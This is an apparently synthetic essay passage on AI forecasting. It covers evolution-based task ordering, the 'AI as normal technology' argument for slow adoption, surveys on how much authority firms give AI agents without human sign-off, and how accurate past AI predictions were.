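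The number deserves little weight, because if the upper end were 10⁴⁰, the same calculation would give 30% before halving. The method is better at predicting the order in which AI will learn tasks. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to make animals good at seeing and moving, but very little time to make people good at science, so Erdil expected AI to be at less of a disadvantage in science. By late 2026, AI had proved famous conjectures, while the best model still failed more than half of XDOF's tests with a two-armed robot.

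Low scores can also mislead in robotics. The best system on Playground's benchmarks improved more in the latest three months than it would have in two years at the previous year's pace.

Erdil's reasoning is better evidence that an AI manager could do the toy buyer's job than it is for when one will. A human buyer gets good at the job after perhaps ten Christmases, so there must be some way to learn it from ten. Current reinforcement learning needs far more. AI could make up the difference by applying what it learns from other work, roughly as people do, but no trend line shows when it will do that well enough.

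### The case for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think forecasters watch the wrong part of the process. The essay separates the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, the decision to adopt them and their spread through the economy. Each happens at its own speed. They expect the full economic effects to take decades, with the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous.

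"Normal" here means comparable to electricity, which is also the best precedent for this view. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories got most of the benefit only in the 1920s. Swapping a steam engine for an electric motor saved little. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

Self-driving cars are a more recent example. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) point out in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people still resist these cars even though they are safer than human drivers. A good safety record may also not be enough to win acceptance for an agent that runs a hospital's purchasing, where the record is much harder to measure.

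Kapoor and colleagues accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between tasks that are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers without a fixed target, expert reviewers rejected the results.

Their opponents can reply that AI is already spreading faster than earlier technologies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. In the surveys it covers, 88% of organisations use AI. Surveys that include firms of every size find lower adoption. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau, although about 41% of people said they used generative AI for work.

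All of these numbers include people who ask a chatbot to tidy up an email. Stanford HAI itself notes that agent use is still at an early stage. Step 5 depends on how much firms let AI do without asking permission.

### What firms let AI do without approval

Surveys from late 2026 seem to show that many firms already let AI make important decisions or act on its own. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% of 1,754 senior leaders said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect failures and recover from them. Even if all of that 6% delegate such decisions, at least 35% of organisations do so without full controls. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off,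 but only 49% can audit every action. In a third survey, of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% said their controls needed to work better (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

In other surveys, firms appear much more cautious. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesale firm in a July survey, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look up information but not take actions. These are the industries closest to the Beer Game. A year earlier, only 6% of 603 business leaders fully trusted agents to run core processes alone (Fortune, 2025). EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that 75% of executives had seen governance, risk or compliance delay AI-driven action, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

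The surveys probably disagree mainly because their questions differ, so the figures of 6% in 2025 and 41% in 2026 don't establish a large increase. An agent that acts without sign-off could be resetting a password or signing a $5 million contract, and each respondent decides what counts as a "material" decision. Several of the sponsors also sell AI products or advice.

One survey repeated its question to firms that use autonomous agents, asking whether they let the agents make some changes to live software on automated checks alone, or plan to within a year. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports that the share saying yes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Much of this 19-point drop may be due to differences in who answered, but the result does not support the idea that firms steadily give AI more authority.

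Together, the surveys count against a simple version of either view. Many firms hand decisions to AI agents before they have good controls, so institutions don't always wait for step 4. But firms that move physical goods still mostly keep agents from acting.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that change will take decades is also hard to test after 20 months. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" something like AI that improves itself breaks the pattern. Lifland and colleagues think this will happen in 2027. If it does, slow adoption so far will be a poor guide to what follows.

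### Which quantities followed their trends

Forecasters did best with quantities that AI companies measure constantly and spend heavily to increase. Computing power grew roughly as AI 2027 predicted, and revenue grew slightly faster. But in a survey of forecasts for 2025, which Epoch AI helped to review, respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

Time horizons also kept growing exponentially, so a forecast that misses by many hours may be off by only a few months. Cotra's 24 hours and Astra's 40 hours are 0.74 doublings apart, which is less than three months of growth at the recent pace and about five months at the older one.

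Scores on a single test were harder to predict, because they can't rise above 100%. Going from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified means eliminating 46% of the failures that remain at 72%, and by mid-2025 models had eliminated only 9%. People in the 2025 survey were also too optimistic about this test. They predicted a score of 88% by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%.

The AI Futures Project's estimates of how much AI speeds up research were too high in 2025 and too low in 2026. Researchers have few good measurements of this speedup, and staff who report their own productivity tend to overrate it. The least successful forecasts were about what China's government would do, how much attention the public would pay to AI, and when hospitals would stop needing radiologists. None of these had a steady trend to extend. Forecasts that AI will run companies also depend on how institutions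 and the public behave, as well as on AI's ability.

### Remembering the hits and forgetting the misses

Extrapolation can look reliable or unreliable depending on which forecasts are chosen as examples. The State of AI Report, an annual review, avoids this problem by grading every prediction it has published. Of the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed.

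Even a full record is hard to interpret without probabilities. A success rate of 48% is impressive if each prediction had a 20% chance of coming true, but poor if each seemed 90% certain. Cotra's ranges are more useful because readers can check whether about 60% of outcomes fall inside such ranges over many forecasts.

Luck also matters when many people make forecasts. Suppose 100 people each predict a different month, out of the next 100, in which an AI will first run a large company. If it happens in that period, one of them will be exactly right and will probably get more interviews than the other 99, whatever method they used.

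People also change their minds too readily after a single event. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay jumped in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* rejected this support and questioned how good people's evidence could be if one product update changed their view of where AI was going. The same question applies to anyone who brought their forecasts forward by years after one impressive model in 2026.
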